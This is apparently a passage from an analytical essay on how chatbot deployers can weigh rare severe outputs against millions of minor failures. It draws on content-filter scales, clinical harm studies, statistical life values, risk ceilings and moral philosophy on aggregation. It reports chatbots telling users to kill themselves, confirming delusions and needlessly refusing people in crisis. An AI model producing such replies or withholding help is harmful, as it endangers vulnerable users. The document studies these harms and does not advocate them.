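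Shebl and colleagues also compared a hospital's incident records with the FMEAs of two teams that had analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, which neither team had listed. The teams mostly gave severity scores between 5 and 7, whereas staff had reported the matching incidents as causing no harm or minor harm. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams may have imagined the worst effect of each failure. A deployer that scores every severe output as a death makes the same mistake, because it implicitly assumes that such an output always causes that harm.

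Defenders of these tools value them mainly for the conversations they start. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, argues that a matrix helps keep a workshop on track and promotes robust discussion, which can be more useful than the rating itself. He accepts most of the critics' findings within the scope of their studies, but he compares judging a poorly defined matrix in isolation to establishing a drug's lethal dose in a laboratory, which doesn't reflect how people use the drug. Even Shebl and colleagues found FMEA useful for helping a team map out a process.

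This is a fair defence of using a matrix to choose which failures to investigate, but it doesn't help a deployer that already knows which two failures it has to trade off.

Engineers can partly fix the arithmetic by making each level stand for a fixed multiple of the one below and then adding the ranks. Krisper describes a car-safety standard that works roughly this way. If each step means ten times as much, adding ranks is the same as multiplying the quantities they represent, apart from rounding. The example product's 2,000,000 minor failures and 10 severe outputs are 5.3 steps apart in frequency. A five-level severity scale spans only four steps, so the minor failures would always rank as worse, no matter how bad people thought a death was.

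### Content filters

Google offers its Gemini models to developers through two services, whose filters score text for harm in different ways. The Gemini API's filters block text according to the probability that it is unsafe, regardless of severity. Google's *Safety settings* illustrates the difference between probability and severity with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might be more likely to count as unsafe, though a reader might consider the second more severe.

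Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes separate scores for probability and severity, each running from 0 to 1 and sorted into four levels from negligible to high. By default, a filter that a developer turns on through Google Cloud's API uses both scores and blocks a reply if either reaches the chosen level. In both services, at least for recent models, these adjustable filters are off unless the developer turns them on. They have categories for harassment and dangerous content but none specifically for self-harm.

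The probability in these filters is the likelihood that a text belongs to a harmful category, not the chance that it will cause harm, which also depends on the reader. It is also too coarse for rare, severe harms. A deployer that counts one severe output as equal to 50,000 needless refusals should block a reply whenever the probability that it is severe exceeds about 1 in 50,000. Google Cloud's sample output labels a probability score of about 0.23 as "negligible", so even the strictest setting would let such a reply through unless its severity score was higher. That score is more than 10,000 times the deployer's threshold, although it may not be a true probability.

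Microsoft grades text on hate, sex, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high. For self-harm, its example of medium severity is an insult that tells the reader to kill themselves. High severity includes instructions for suicide and text that glorifies it. The message Reddy received would probably count as medium, so a deployer that blocked only high-severity text would let it through. Microsoft's example of low severity is a plea for advice from someone who is having thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide, and who may be in more danger than the person who receives the insult.

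According to Microsoft's *Harm categories in Azure AI Content Safety*, the severity level is meant to reflect the consequences of showing the text. The service can score severity from 0 to 7 or on a shortened scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6. These scores are ordinal, so a 6 doesn't mean three times as much harm as a 2.

Neither company's levels account for who is reading. *A Proposal for Evaluating the Operational Risk for ChatBots* (2025) partly does so, by multiplying its risk scores by a factor for the industry and, for some risks, another for the age range of the intended users. These factors apply to a whole product, so they would be the same for a calm adult and a suicidal one.

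### Clinical harm scales

Doctors grade harm by what happens to a patient. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, applied this approach to medical advice from language models. They took 100 cases based on written questions doctors had sent to specialists and listed 4,249 actions someone might recommend, such as ordering a blood test. Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9 for whether its expected benefits outweighed its expected harms.

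An error's severity depends on how far the action's rating is from the middle of the scale. Recommending an action rated 1 is a severe error, 2 a moderate one and 3 a mild one. Failing to recommend an action rated 9 is a severe error, 8 a moderate one and 7 a mild one. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe.

The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Recommending nothing at all could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any system tested. These results give chatbot deployers a reason to count a missing warning or an unhelpful refusal as potentially severe, particularly in at-risk conversations.

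For their overall score, Wu and colleagues weighted mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. They tried many combinations and chose one for which small adjustments to the weights barely changed the ranking of the models. This is a sensible way to get a stable ranking, but it doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. If a deployer used these weights, the example product's ten severe outputs a week would count as much as 240 mild harms, while its minor failures would count as much as 2,000,000.

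The doctors' ratings of clearly right or wrong actions fell within a three-point range 95.5% of the time. But ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement, even though a 7 makes an omission mild and a 9 makes it severe, a 24-fold difference in weight. In 84% of cases the ratings were identical or nearly so, but a single point can still separate moderate from severe. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that judgements of severe harm are noisy and that their raters were mostly specialists at academic hospitals.

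### Injuries as fractions of a death

Transport safety bodies publish ratios for weighing injuries against deaths. Britain's railways measure total harm in *fatalities and weighted injuries*, which counts each injury as a fraction of a death, using weights published by the rail safety body RSSB. American road regulators use a similar set of weights, which appears in *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026) from FMCSA, the federal agency that oversees lorry and bus safety.

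| Scheme | Harm | Fraction of a death |
|---|---|---|
| British rail | Specified injury to a worker, such as most fractures | 0.125 |
| British rail | Injury that sends a passenger straight to hospital | 0.025 |
| British rail | Shock that keeps a worker off for more than seven days | 0.01 |
| British rail | Other shock or trauma | 0.001 |
| British rail | Other physical injury | 0.001 |
| US roads | Critical injury | 0.593 |
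| US roads | Severe injury | 0.266 |
| US roads | Serious injury | 0.105 |
| US roads | Moderate injury | 0.047 |
| US roads | Minor injury | 0.003 |

An organisation can use such weights to combine very different accidents into one total. For example, RSSB puts the risk to track workers at 10.56 fatalities and weighted injuries a year.

The fractions are partly conventions. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Fatalities and weighted serious injuries (FWSIs)* counts every serious injury as 0.1 of a death. According to RSSB's *Evaluating Safety through Fatalities Weighted Injuries* (2021), Britain revised its weights in January 2021, mainly to match new legal categories of injury. The revision cut the weight of a passenger's shock at witnessing a death from 1/200 of a death to 1/1,000. This fivefold change is large for an accident report, but small compared with the uncertainties in the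 chatbot calculation.

American regulators also assign a dollar value to the death itself. The *value of a statistical life* is the total amount that a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that should prevent one death among them. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, the value is $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives that as the current figure, for 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and it has risen because of inflation and rising incomes.

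### The break-even cost of a minor failure

Suppose that one severe output in 1,000 leads to a death. The example product's ten severe outputs a week then cause 0.01 deaths, or about one every two years. Dividing these among the minor failures gives the point at which the two totals match:

$$\frac{10 \times 0.001}{2{,}000{,}000} = 5 \times 10^{-9}$$

The minor failures do more total harm if each is more than five billionths as bad as a death. If a life is valued at $14.2 million, that threshold is 7.1 cents per failure.

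Injury scales don't help us judge whether a minor failure is bad enough to reach the break-even point, because even the mildest injury on the American scale counts as 0.003 of a death, which is 600,000 times that point. Lost time is a better guide. The US Department of Transportation also puts a dollar value on time, in its *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis*, because safety rules sometimes slow people down. The last column of the table uses an invented value of $20 an hour.

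| Chance that a severe output leads to a death | Weekly cost of the deaths | Break-even cost of a minor failure | Equivalent in lost time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $14.2 million | $7.10 | 21 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | $1.42 million | 71 cents | 2 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $142,000 | 7.1 cents | 13 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | $14,200 | 0.71 cents | 1.3 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1,420 | 0.071 cents | 0.13 seconds |

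If a minor failure costs 10 cents on average, the minor failures cost $200,000 a week in total. They outweigh the severe outputs if 1 in 1,000 severe outputs leads to a death, but not if 1 in 100 does. At 1 cent each, the minor failures cost $20,000 a week and outweigh the severe outputs only in the last two rows.

The average cost of a minor failure can be hard to guess, because most minor failures cost almost nothing. If 99 in 100 are harmless and the other wastes half an hour worth $10, the average is already 10 cents. But a deployer can measure the average fairly well by timing how long users spend correcting a wrong answer, or by asking what discount they would accept for a chatbot that refuses more often.

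The value of a life is more controversial, but doubling it only doubles the break-even cost, to 14.2 cents. The number of severe outputs is harder to estimate, though monitoring can narrow the range. The chance that a severe output causes harm is the least known of the four. Nobody has run a trial to measure it, and it can't be calculated from the chat logs of people who died. It also depends heavily on who receives the outputs. With the invented death rates used earlier for at-risk and other conversations, the break-even cost is about 0.2 cents if severe outputs occur at random, and 42 cents if they are a thousand times as common in at-risk conversations as in others.

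A deployer choosing a safeguard needs the same inputs, but uses them to compare the value of preventing severe outputs with the cost of the added minor failures. If a severe output has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing death, preventing it is worth $14,200. The safeguard described earlier adds 20,000 minor failures for each severe output it prevents, so it is worthwhile if each minor failure costs less than 71 cents.

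### Harms a death-based scale omits

The calculation so far treats a severe output as harmless if nobody dies from it, but Reddy was scared for more than a day. British rail's older weights counted shock from verbal assault as 1/1,000 of a death. If each of the example product's ten severe outputs a week does that much harm through fear, the total is equivalent to 0.01 deaths a week, the same as the number of deaths in the 1 in 1,000 case. Including fear would double the break-even cost in that case to 14.2 cents.

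The same weight would be much less plausible for grief. The shock to five close relatives of someone who died by suicide would count as 0.005 of a death, which few bereaved families would accept as a measure of their loss. RSSB designed the weight for people caught up in railway incidents, and it may not suit lasting harm.

Dependence on a chatbot is even harder to weigh, because there is no single event to count. Health economists measure lasting conditions in *quality-adjusted life years*, which count a year in full health as 1 and a year in poor health as less. Suppose a person who dies loses 40 such years and a dependent user loses 1% of one. Each dependent user then counts as 1/4,000 of a death. At a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, severe outputs cause 0.52 deaths a year. It would take 2,080 dependent users, or about 1 in 24,000 of the example product's users, to equal that harm.

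Loss of trust may indirectly lead to deaths. Someone who gets a cruel reply after mentioning suicide might not ask for help again, from a chatbot or from a person. If they later die, the only record in the log may be one bad reply from months earlier. Any weight for this harm would be close to a guess, but leaving it out gives it a weight of zero.

### Who sets the weights

A deployer that sets its own weights has a conflict of interest, because it bears most of the commercial cost of a less useful chatbot while users and their families bear most of the harm from a severe output. No other group is well placed to choose all the weights either.

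Clinicians know most about what a reply might do to a suicidal reader, but that knowledge helps more with estimating the chance of harm than with judging how much worse a death is than a wasted minute. Wu and colleagues told their doctors to rate only medical harm to the patient and to ignore financial costs. Users know how minor failures affect them, but they are less reliable judges of severe ones, since people who had apparently adopted false beliefs often gave those conversations a thumbs-up.

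Bereaved families can describe harms that a scale based on deaths misses, and they notice patterns in the logs that a company might overlook. However, few people who benefited from a frank conversation with a chatbot will take part in the same discussions to argue for keeping such conversations possible.

The general public both uses chatbots and bears the risk, and the value of a statistical life is already based on ordinary people's choices about small risks. But if each life were valued by that person's own choices, saving a suicidal person could wrongly be counted as worth nothing, because they might pay nothing to lower their own risk. Using one value for everyone avoids this problem.

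Even a single value can be disputed. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value children's lives at twice the adult rate. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, citing legal and fairness problems, according to a summary by PolicyRisk (2026). A deployer whose best-known cases involve teenagers will also have to decide whether to value children's lives more than adults'.

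Using a language model to assign the weights wouldn't remove the disagreement. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which uses a panel of models to grade medical answers, cites a study in which each model was consistent with itself, but agreement between different models' absolute scores was only about 0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wu and colleagues' automated grader agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another, but its task was to check whether an answer contained actions that doctors had already rated. Models may therefore be poor at choosing weights but useful for applying them once people have chosen them.

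Clinicians can estimate the chance of harm, users can judge how bad minor failures are, and a panel drawn from the public, including bereaved relatives, can decide how minor failures compare with severe harms, or whether to add them together at all. If the deployer then publishes the resulting ratio, such as one death to 200 million minor failures, outsiders can check whether the deployer's safeguards are consistent with it.

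## Rules for choosing between few severe and many minor harms

A published ratio settles a decision only if the deployer is willing to add up all the harms and choose the option with the smallest total. Other rules give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and some philosophers deny that any number of small harms can outweigh a death.

Suppose an update to the example product would cut minor failures from 2,000,000 to 1,000,000 a week but raise severe outputs from 10 to 12 a week. The engineers can't separate the two effects, so the deployer has to accept both or neither.

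### Minimising expected harm

The update produces two more severe outputs and a million fewer minor failures, so it lowers expected harm if one severe output does less harm than 500,000 minor failures.

If a life is valued at $14.2 million and a minor failure at 10 cents, the update prevents $100,000 worth of minor failures a week. If 1 in 1,000 severe outputs leads to a death, the two extra severe outputs cost $28,400 and the deployer should release the update. If 1 in 100 does, they cost $284,000 and the deployer should not release it.

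The answer therefore depends on a probability that nobody has measured. Some people would also object to the favourable case, in which the deployer accepts about one extra death every ten years to make the chatbot more convenient for its users.

### Conditional value at risk

*Conditional value at risk* is the average loss in the worst fraction of cases. Financial firms use it because an ordinary average can hide a small chance of ruin. If the losses in $N$ conversations, ranked from worst to best, are $L_1, L_2, \dots, L_N$, and $\alpha$ is the chosen fraction, then

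$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{j=1}^{\alpha N} L_j$$

Let a minor failure be a loss of 1 and a severe output a loss of $W$. At the common level of 1%, the deployer averages the losses from the worst 1,000,000 of its 100 million weekly conversations. These consist of 10 severe outputs and 999,990 minor failures before the update, and 12 severe outputs and 999,988 minor failures after it. The million minor failures that the update removes don't affect the average, because enough remain to fill the rest of the worst 1,000,000. The average therefore rises whenever $W$ is more than 1. A deployer using this rule would reject the update even if a severe output were only twice as bad as a needless refusal.

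| Worst fraction | Conversations averaged | Minor failures among them, before and after | Effect of the update on the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000,000 | 1,999,990 and 1,000,000 | Falls if $W$ is below about 500,000 |
| 1.5% | 1,500,000 | 1,499,990 and 1,000,000 | Falls if $W$ is below about 250,000 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 999,990 and 999,988 | Rises |
| 1 in 5 million | 20 | 10 and 8 | Rises by about a fifth |
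| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 0 and 0 | None |

To focus on severe outputs, the deployer has to set the fraction slightly above the rate at which they occur. At exactly 1 in 10 million, the worst ten conversations all contain severe outputs with or without the update, so the average stays the same. At 1 in 5 million, the increase is clear, but minor failures have almost no influence on the average. The deployer would therefore have to reject this update even if it eliminated minor failures altogether.

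Investment losses vary by degrees, so a small change in the fraction of worst outcomes counted usually changes the result only slightly. The example product has just two sizes of loss, so the choice of fraction can determine which option looks better. Choosing 2% comes close to minimising expected harm, while choosing 1 in 5 million comes close to ignoring minor failures. A deployer using conditional value at risk therefore still has to decide how to weigh severe harms against minor ones.

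The period over which the deployer totals its losses also matters. If it totals them by week and 1 in 1,000 severe outputs leads to a death, about 1% of weeks include a death. The worst 1% of weeks then average about one death each with or without the update, so the extra deaths barely change that average.

### A risk ceiling

Under a risk ceiling, the deployer considers only versions whose severe-output rate does not exceed a fixed maximum, then chooses the one with the lowest expected harm. If the ceiling is the present rate of 1 in 10 million, the deployer rejects the update. If the ceiling is 1.5 in 10 million, the update is eligible and the deployer compares expected harms as before.

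Enforcing a ceiling doesn't require knowing how often a severe output leads to a death. A ceiling also limits what a deployer can do by choosing weights in its own favour. The drawback is an abrupt change at the limit. With a ceiling of 12 severe outputs a week, the deployer could accept two more in return for a modest improvement, but would have to refuse a thirteenth even if it eliminated every minor failure.

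Enforcement is also slow. Even if monitoring caught every severe output, each version would have to run for about 43 weeks to give an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 10 per week from 12.

A deployer could meet a ceiling on the overall rate of harm without making anyone safer. Attracting another 100 million trivial conversations a week, for example, would halve the rate. A separate ceiling for at-risk conversations prevents this, because adding trivial conversations wouldn't change the rate among at-risk ones.

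### Absolute priority for preventing deaths

Under absolute priority, the deployer prevents as many deaths as it can and considers lesser harms only to break ties. It rejects the update because two more severe outputs would raise the chance of a death. Taken literally, the rule also requires withdrawing the product, no matter how many useful conversations would be lost, because withdrawal would reduce severe outputs from ten to zero.

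The deployer could escape this conclusion by counting the deaths that its chatbot prevents. If 1 in 1,000 severe outputs leads to a death, good replies would need to save one life per 15 million at-risk conversations to offset the deaths the chatbot causes. Above that rate, absolute priority would require the deployer to keep offering the chatbot. The same reasoning could justify the update. If one in 500 million of the failures recorded as minor led to a death, removing a million of them a week would prevent as many deaths as the two extra severe outputs cause. Nobody can measure rates that low, so a deployer applying absolute priority would have to guess.

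### Whether small harms can add up to a death

Few people think preventing deaths should always come first, but many believe that no number of headaches could be as bad as one death. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues against this belief with a chain of comparisons. A mild ankle sprain is worse than a mild headache, but enough headaches are worse than one sprain. Enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle, and so on up to some terrible mutilation, enough cases of which would be worse than one death. If "worse than" is transitive, enough headaches are worse than one death.

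Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject some step in the chain. Rejecting the step at the top means holding that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, replies that the argument relies on a false assumption. He also doubts the speed-limit analogy that Norcross uses to make the conclusion easier to accept. Most Americans see no duty to impose a national limit of 50 miles an hour, although it would very probably save many lives and sacrifice only convenience.

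Norcross's second argument in *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998) concerns risk. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would kill five on average. It is also better for five million people to run that risk than for all of them to have a headache for a day. Together, these judgements imply that one death is better than five million headaches. The deployer faces a similar choice, because the update offers users a little convenience in exchange for a very small risk.

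The philosopher T. M. Scanlon is the best-known opponent of adding up harms in this way. In an example from his book *What We Owe to Each Other*, equipment has fallen on a man named Jones in a television station. He is getting extremely painful shocks, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they should do so however many people are watching. Bertram (2006), who quotes the example in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, doubts that most people would agree.

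Scanlon's reason comes from his theory, contractualism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that, under this theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and people may object only on their own behalf. Each viewer can complain of missing fifteen minutes of football, which is trivial beside Jones's complaint. No viewer misses a million times that amount, just as no user of the example product suffers a million minor failures.

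*Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) summarises the philosopher Derek Parfit's objection that such choices recur. Suppose someone can either give one person an extra year of life or give everyone else an extra minute. If this choice comes up once for each person in a group of a million, always choosing the year gives everyone one extra year, while always choosing the minutes gives everyone almost two. A deployer that releases updates every few weeks is in a similar position, and could make all its users worse off through a series of decisions that were each made out of care.

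A contractualist can answer that people should judge the principle for the whole series, and that each would then choose the minutes. This answer works when the same people take turns gaining and losing, but it works less well for chatbots if the severe outputs keep reaching a small group of suicidal users.

### Limited aggregation

Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, defends a position between Norcross's and Scanlon's. Small claims can add up to outweigh a larger one, but only if each is strong enough to be *relevant* to it. A claim is relevant if a person could permissibly avoid the smaller harm himself instead of sparing a stranger the larger one. A person may save himself from paraplegia instead of saving a stranger's life, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. Headaches don't count against a death at all, because nobody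 may let a stranger die to avoid one.

Many people share this pattern of judgements. Of 532 respondents to an online survey, mostly recruited through philosophy circles, 63.9% said some number of paraplegias could outweigh a death but no number of headaches could. Only 4.1% said both could. Voorhoeve points out that the sample is unrepresentative even of philosophers.

A needless refusal clearly fails the test. If a deployer had to choose between preventing a million refusals and preventing a certain death, it would have to prevent the death. But Voorhoeve allows small ailments to count when they occasionally turn serious, as when a cold develops into a life-threatening lung infection. By the same reasoning, a refusal can count if it leaves an at-risk user without help, though not if the user is a student who isn't at risk.

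Critics object that the view lets an option that nobody will take change the decision. Suppose enough severed fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia, and a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, but losing a finger is too minor to count against a death. On this view, someone choosing between saving the fingers and preventing the paraplegias should save the fingers. If saving one person from death is added as a third option, the fingers no longer count, so they should prevent the paraplegias, even though the added option is not chosen.

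Voorhoeve replies that promises work the same way. Housing an asylum seeker in a spare room is generous but not obligatory, so a person may keep the room empty. If she has promised the room to a friend, she may no longer keep it empty, but she may give it to the asylum seeker instead of the friend. The promise changes what she should do even though she doesn't carry it out.

This is a good answer for single choices, but deployers also combine choices. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* discusses a related problem. When two groups of claims each lose to a competing group, merging the two losing groups and merging the two winning groups can reverse the result. The paper argues that supporters of limited aggregation can't avoid such reversals but can accept them. A deployer that followed this view might therefore reject two updates separately but approve them together, which would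 give it an incentive to bundle or separate updates to get the result it wanted.

Voorhoeve deals only with harms that are certain. If 1 in 1,000 severe outputs leads to a death, the update raises the average user's risk of dying by about 1 in 480 million a year. Avoiding a needless refusal might well be relevant to a risk that small, although it isn't relevant to a death. The deployer therefore has to decide whether to compare refusals with each user's risk or with the death that eventually occurs.

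### Prior risk or eventual harm

The philosopher Johann Frick argues for judging such choices by the risk each person faces beforehand. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. The first vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. A third fully protects 999,000 children but is certain to fail for 1,000 whose names the doctors know.

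Frick prefers the second vaccine to the first. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine gives each child 8 and the second gives each child 9.99 on average. Even if a child died, doctors could tell the parents that the second vaccine had been the best choice for that child. They couldn't say this to the parents of the 1,000 children for whom the third vaccine was certain to fail, so Frick ranks it last.

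If severe outputs affect users at random, the update resembles the second vaccine. Each user avoids about one minor failure a year, a benefit worth 10 cents, and accepts the 1 in 480 million risk, a cost of about 3 cents, so the deployer can justify the update to everyone.

If both extra severe outputs reach at-risk conversations, where 1 in 100 leads to a death, the update looks more like the third vaccine. Among the 75,000 users at risk at any time, there would be about one extra death a year, a risk of about 1 in 72,000 each. At the same value of life, that risk costs each of them almost $200, and in return they avoid one minor failure. If a minor failure costs 10 cents, minimising expected harm also counts against the update. At 50 cents, it favours release, because the update saves $500,000 a week in minor failures and costs $284,000 in deaths. Frick's view still counts against the update,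 because each at-risk user gains 50 cents and loses almost $200.

Rüger objects that this approach gives ignorance too much importance. In his example, a villain will either shoot one hostage dead or disfigure 25 others, leaving each of them with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If everyone can see that Zeta would be the one to die, contractualists protect her. If the hostages are in opaque boxes and nobody knows who is in which, each of them has a better prospect if the villain fires the fatal shot, so Frick's view favours letting him, even though the harms are the same. A deployer could exploit this by never finding out which users receive its severe outputs, so that everyone's risk appeared equal.

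Frick's best reply is that his justification depends on "justifiable limits on the resources" that people spend finding out who is in danger. A deployer that already runs a classifier for suicidal messages can't easily claim that this information is unavailable.

The alternative is to judge by who ends up harmed, which is how Scanlon originally approached risk. This gives the person who dies the strongest complaint, however unlikely the death was. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it seems to forbid driving, because someone in a large city will eventually die in a blameless accident. Scanlon and most other contractualists now consider prior risk, either alone or together with outcomes.

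Taking the outcome-based view, Zameska (2025) argues in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* that two acts with the same expected deaths can still differ morally. Firing a six-chamber revolver loaded with one round at a person carries the same chance of a death as destroying a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. Zameska would choose to destroy the box, because it may contain nobody to whom one owes a justification. A deployer whose monitoring has shown that suicidal people use its product is closer to the revolver case.

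Combining the two approaches fits chatbots fairly well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Frances Kamm, in which a city lets ambulances speed because this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Many people accept that policy but think a driver must still brake for a pedestrian in the road, even if the five patients on board will die as a result. Similarly, a deployer might be justified in releasing an update with a small prior risk, but not in ignoring a suicidal user whom its classifier has just flagged, even if intervening would inconvenience others.

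Prior risk is hardest to defend to people who get nothing in return, such as a relative whom a deluded user attacks. The contractualist's best answer is that even these people benefit from living in a society that allows somewhat risky activities. This answer supports having chatbots more strongly than it supports any particular update.

### Telling someone to die and failing to help

Encouraging a suicidal user to die seems worse than refusing to talk to that user, even if both carry the same chance of death. Contractualists can explain why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they regard torture as morally much worse than similar injuries from lightning, because another agent inflicts the suffering.

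A chatbot's harmful reply falls somewhere between an insult from a person and a lightning strike. Nobody at the company chose the words or wanted the user to read them, but the company built and released the product. The clearest wrong is the company's failure to use a reasonable remedy, if it knew its product gave such replies. That applies equally to a company that knows its chatbot abandons people in crisis.

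A better argument for treating causing harm differently from failing to help is that a person whom a chatbot talks into suicide would have been better off without the product, while a person it merely fails to help is usually no worse off than before. This distinction weakens once someone relies on the chatbot instead of on other people. The Habib lawsuit alleges both kinds of wrong in the same conversations.

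Norcross argues that even if causing a death is worse than allowing one, it can only be worse by some finite factor, such as ten or a hundred. Otherwise it would be better to let everyone on Earth die than to kill one person. So this difference could justify multiplying the weight of deaths that severe outputs cause, but not giving them absolute priority.

If 1 in 1,000 severe outputs leads to a death and each minor failure is valued at 10 cents, any multiplier above 3.5 would reverse the decision to release the update. A multiplier can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a stricter filter prevents one death that the chatbot would have encouraged but causes five by refusing to talk to people in crisis. With a multiplier of ten, the one death would count as ten, so the deployer would install the filter even though four more people would die.

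A small extra weight is defensible for harm from replies that actively encourage death, because these replies leave people worse off than having no chatbot would. The deployer should state this weight separately from the chance of harm and the value of a life, so that outsiders can see how many additional deaths it would accept to avoid causing one itself.

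## Acceptable-risk thresholds from product safety

A deployer that adopts a risk ceiling must choose a number for it, and could borrow one that engineers or regulators have set for factories, aircraft or household goods. But these limits are set per unit of exposure, such as a flight hour or a year of one person's life, and whether a chatbot meets one can depend on how the deployer converts that unit to chatbot use.

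### Who sets the limit

Some widely used safety standards set no numerical limit on acceptable risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, requires the manufacturer to set and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. The manufacturer then repeatedly assesses the device and reduces its risks until the device meets the criteria.

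The manufacturer has to set the criteria before testing, because otherwise it could choose a limit just above its own results. A chatbot deployer could follow the same procedure, but without an outside reviewer it would be judging its own product.

Developers can avoid setting a numerical risk threshold by comparing a new product with existing ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB, under which a new system must be no riskier than the current state of the art. Many AI developers make similar comparisons, but with different baselines, including earlier models and competitors' models. These comparisons can let risk rise gradually. If one company accepts 12 severe outputs a week instead of 10, its competitors can use 12 as their baseline.

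### Yearly risk of death

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions according to one person's chance of dying from an activity in a year.

| Yearly risk of death | Region | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits |
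| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Usually nothing beyond good practice |

In June 2025 HSE announced that it was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of this framework.

HSE's framework combines an upper limit on risk with a comparison of costs and benefits. Above the limit, benefits almost never justify the risk. In the tolerable region below it, an operator must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. HSE also expects operators to follow established good practice regardless of their risk estimates. By that standard, a deployer couldn't stop offering crisis contacts to suicidal users just because it had calculated a low risk.

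HSE calls the numbers guidelines and notes that the upper limits are rarely the deciding factor. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 13,000 workers in farming, forestry and related industries died at work, and about 1 in 390,000 in services. Public concern often matters more. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing providers of adventure activities, although few people had died in such activities. HSE attributes this to the very high standard of care that society expects from organisations that are responsible for young people. The deaths of teenagers who used chatbots could have a similar effect.

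In an earlier document, HSE set out limits for nuclear power and warned that they don't apply to every industry. Industry has often used them anyway. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticizes the results.

### Flight hours and large accidents

Aviation regulators limit how often a machine may fail rather than how much risk one person may face. Ziosi and colleagues report that, under the US standard, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once per billion flight hours.

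The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where this figure comes from. Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of accidents, or four in every 10 million flight hours. Engineers aimed for fewer than one, and assumed that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the total equally among them gives

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} \text{ per flight hour}$$

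The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also defines the standard in words. In *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), an "extremely improbable" failure is one not expected to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of a given type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years accumulates 75 million flight hours. At a rate of one in a billion flight hours, a given failure has about a 7% chance of ever occurring in that fleet.

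As with the division by 100, a deployer can divide its limit on total risk among the kinds of severe output, such as encouragement of suicide, confirmation of delusions and lethal medical advice. If it allowed each kind the full limit, it would accept several times as much total risk as it intended.

The flight hour is a poor unit for chatbots. If conversations with the example product average ten minutes, people use it for about 870 million hours a year. A limit of one failure per billion hours would allow 0.87 failures a year, while the product produces 520 severe outputs. If only outputs that lead to a death count as failures, the product passes if fewer than 1 in 600 severe outputs lead to one. But if conversations lasted twice as long, the product could cause twice as many deaths and still pass. A companion app that kept lonely people talking for hours would get the highest limit, even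 though long involvement features prominently in the known self-harm cases.

HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. Engineers draw an *FN curve*, which shows how often an activity causes accidents that kill $N$ or more people, and the tolerable frequency falls as $N$ rises. For a single major industrial site, HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. One way to extend this limit to larger accidents is

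$$F(N) = \frac{1}{5{,}000} \times \left(\frac{50}{N}\right)^a$$

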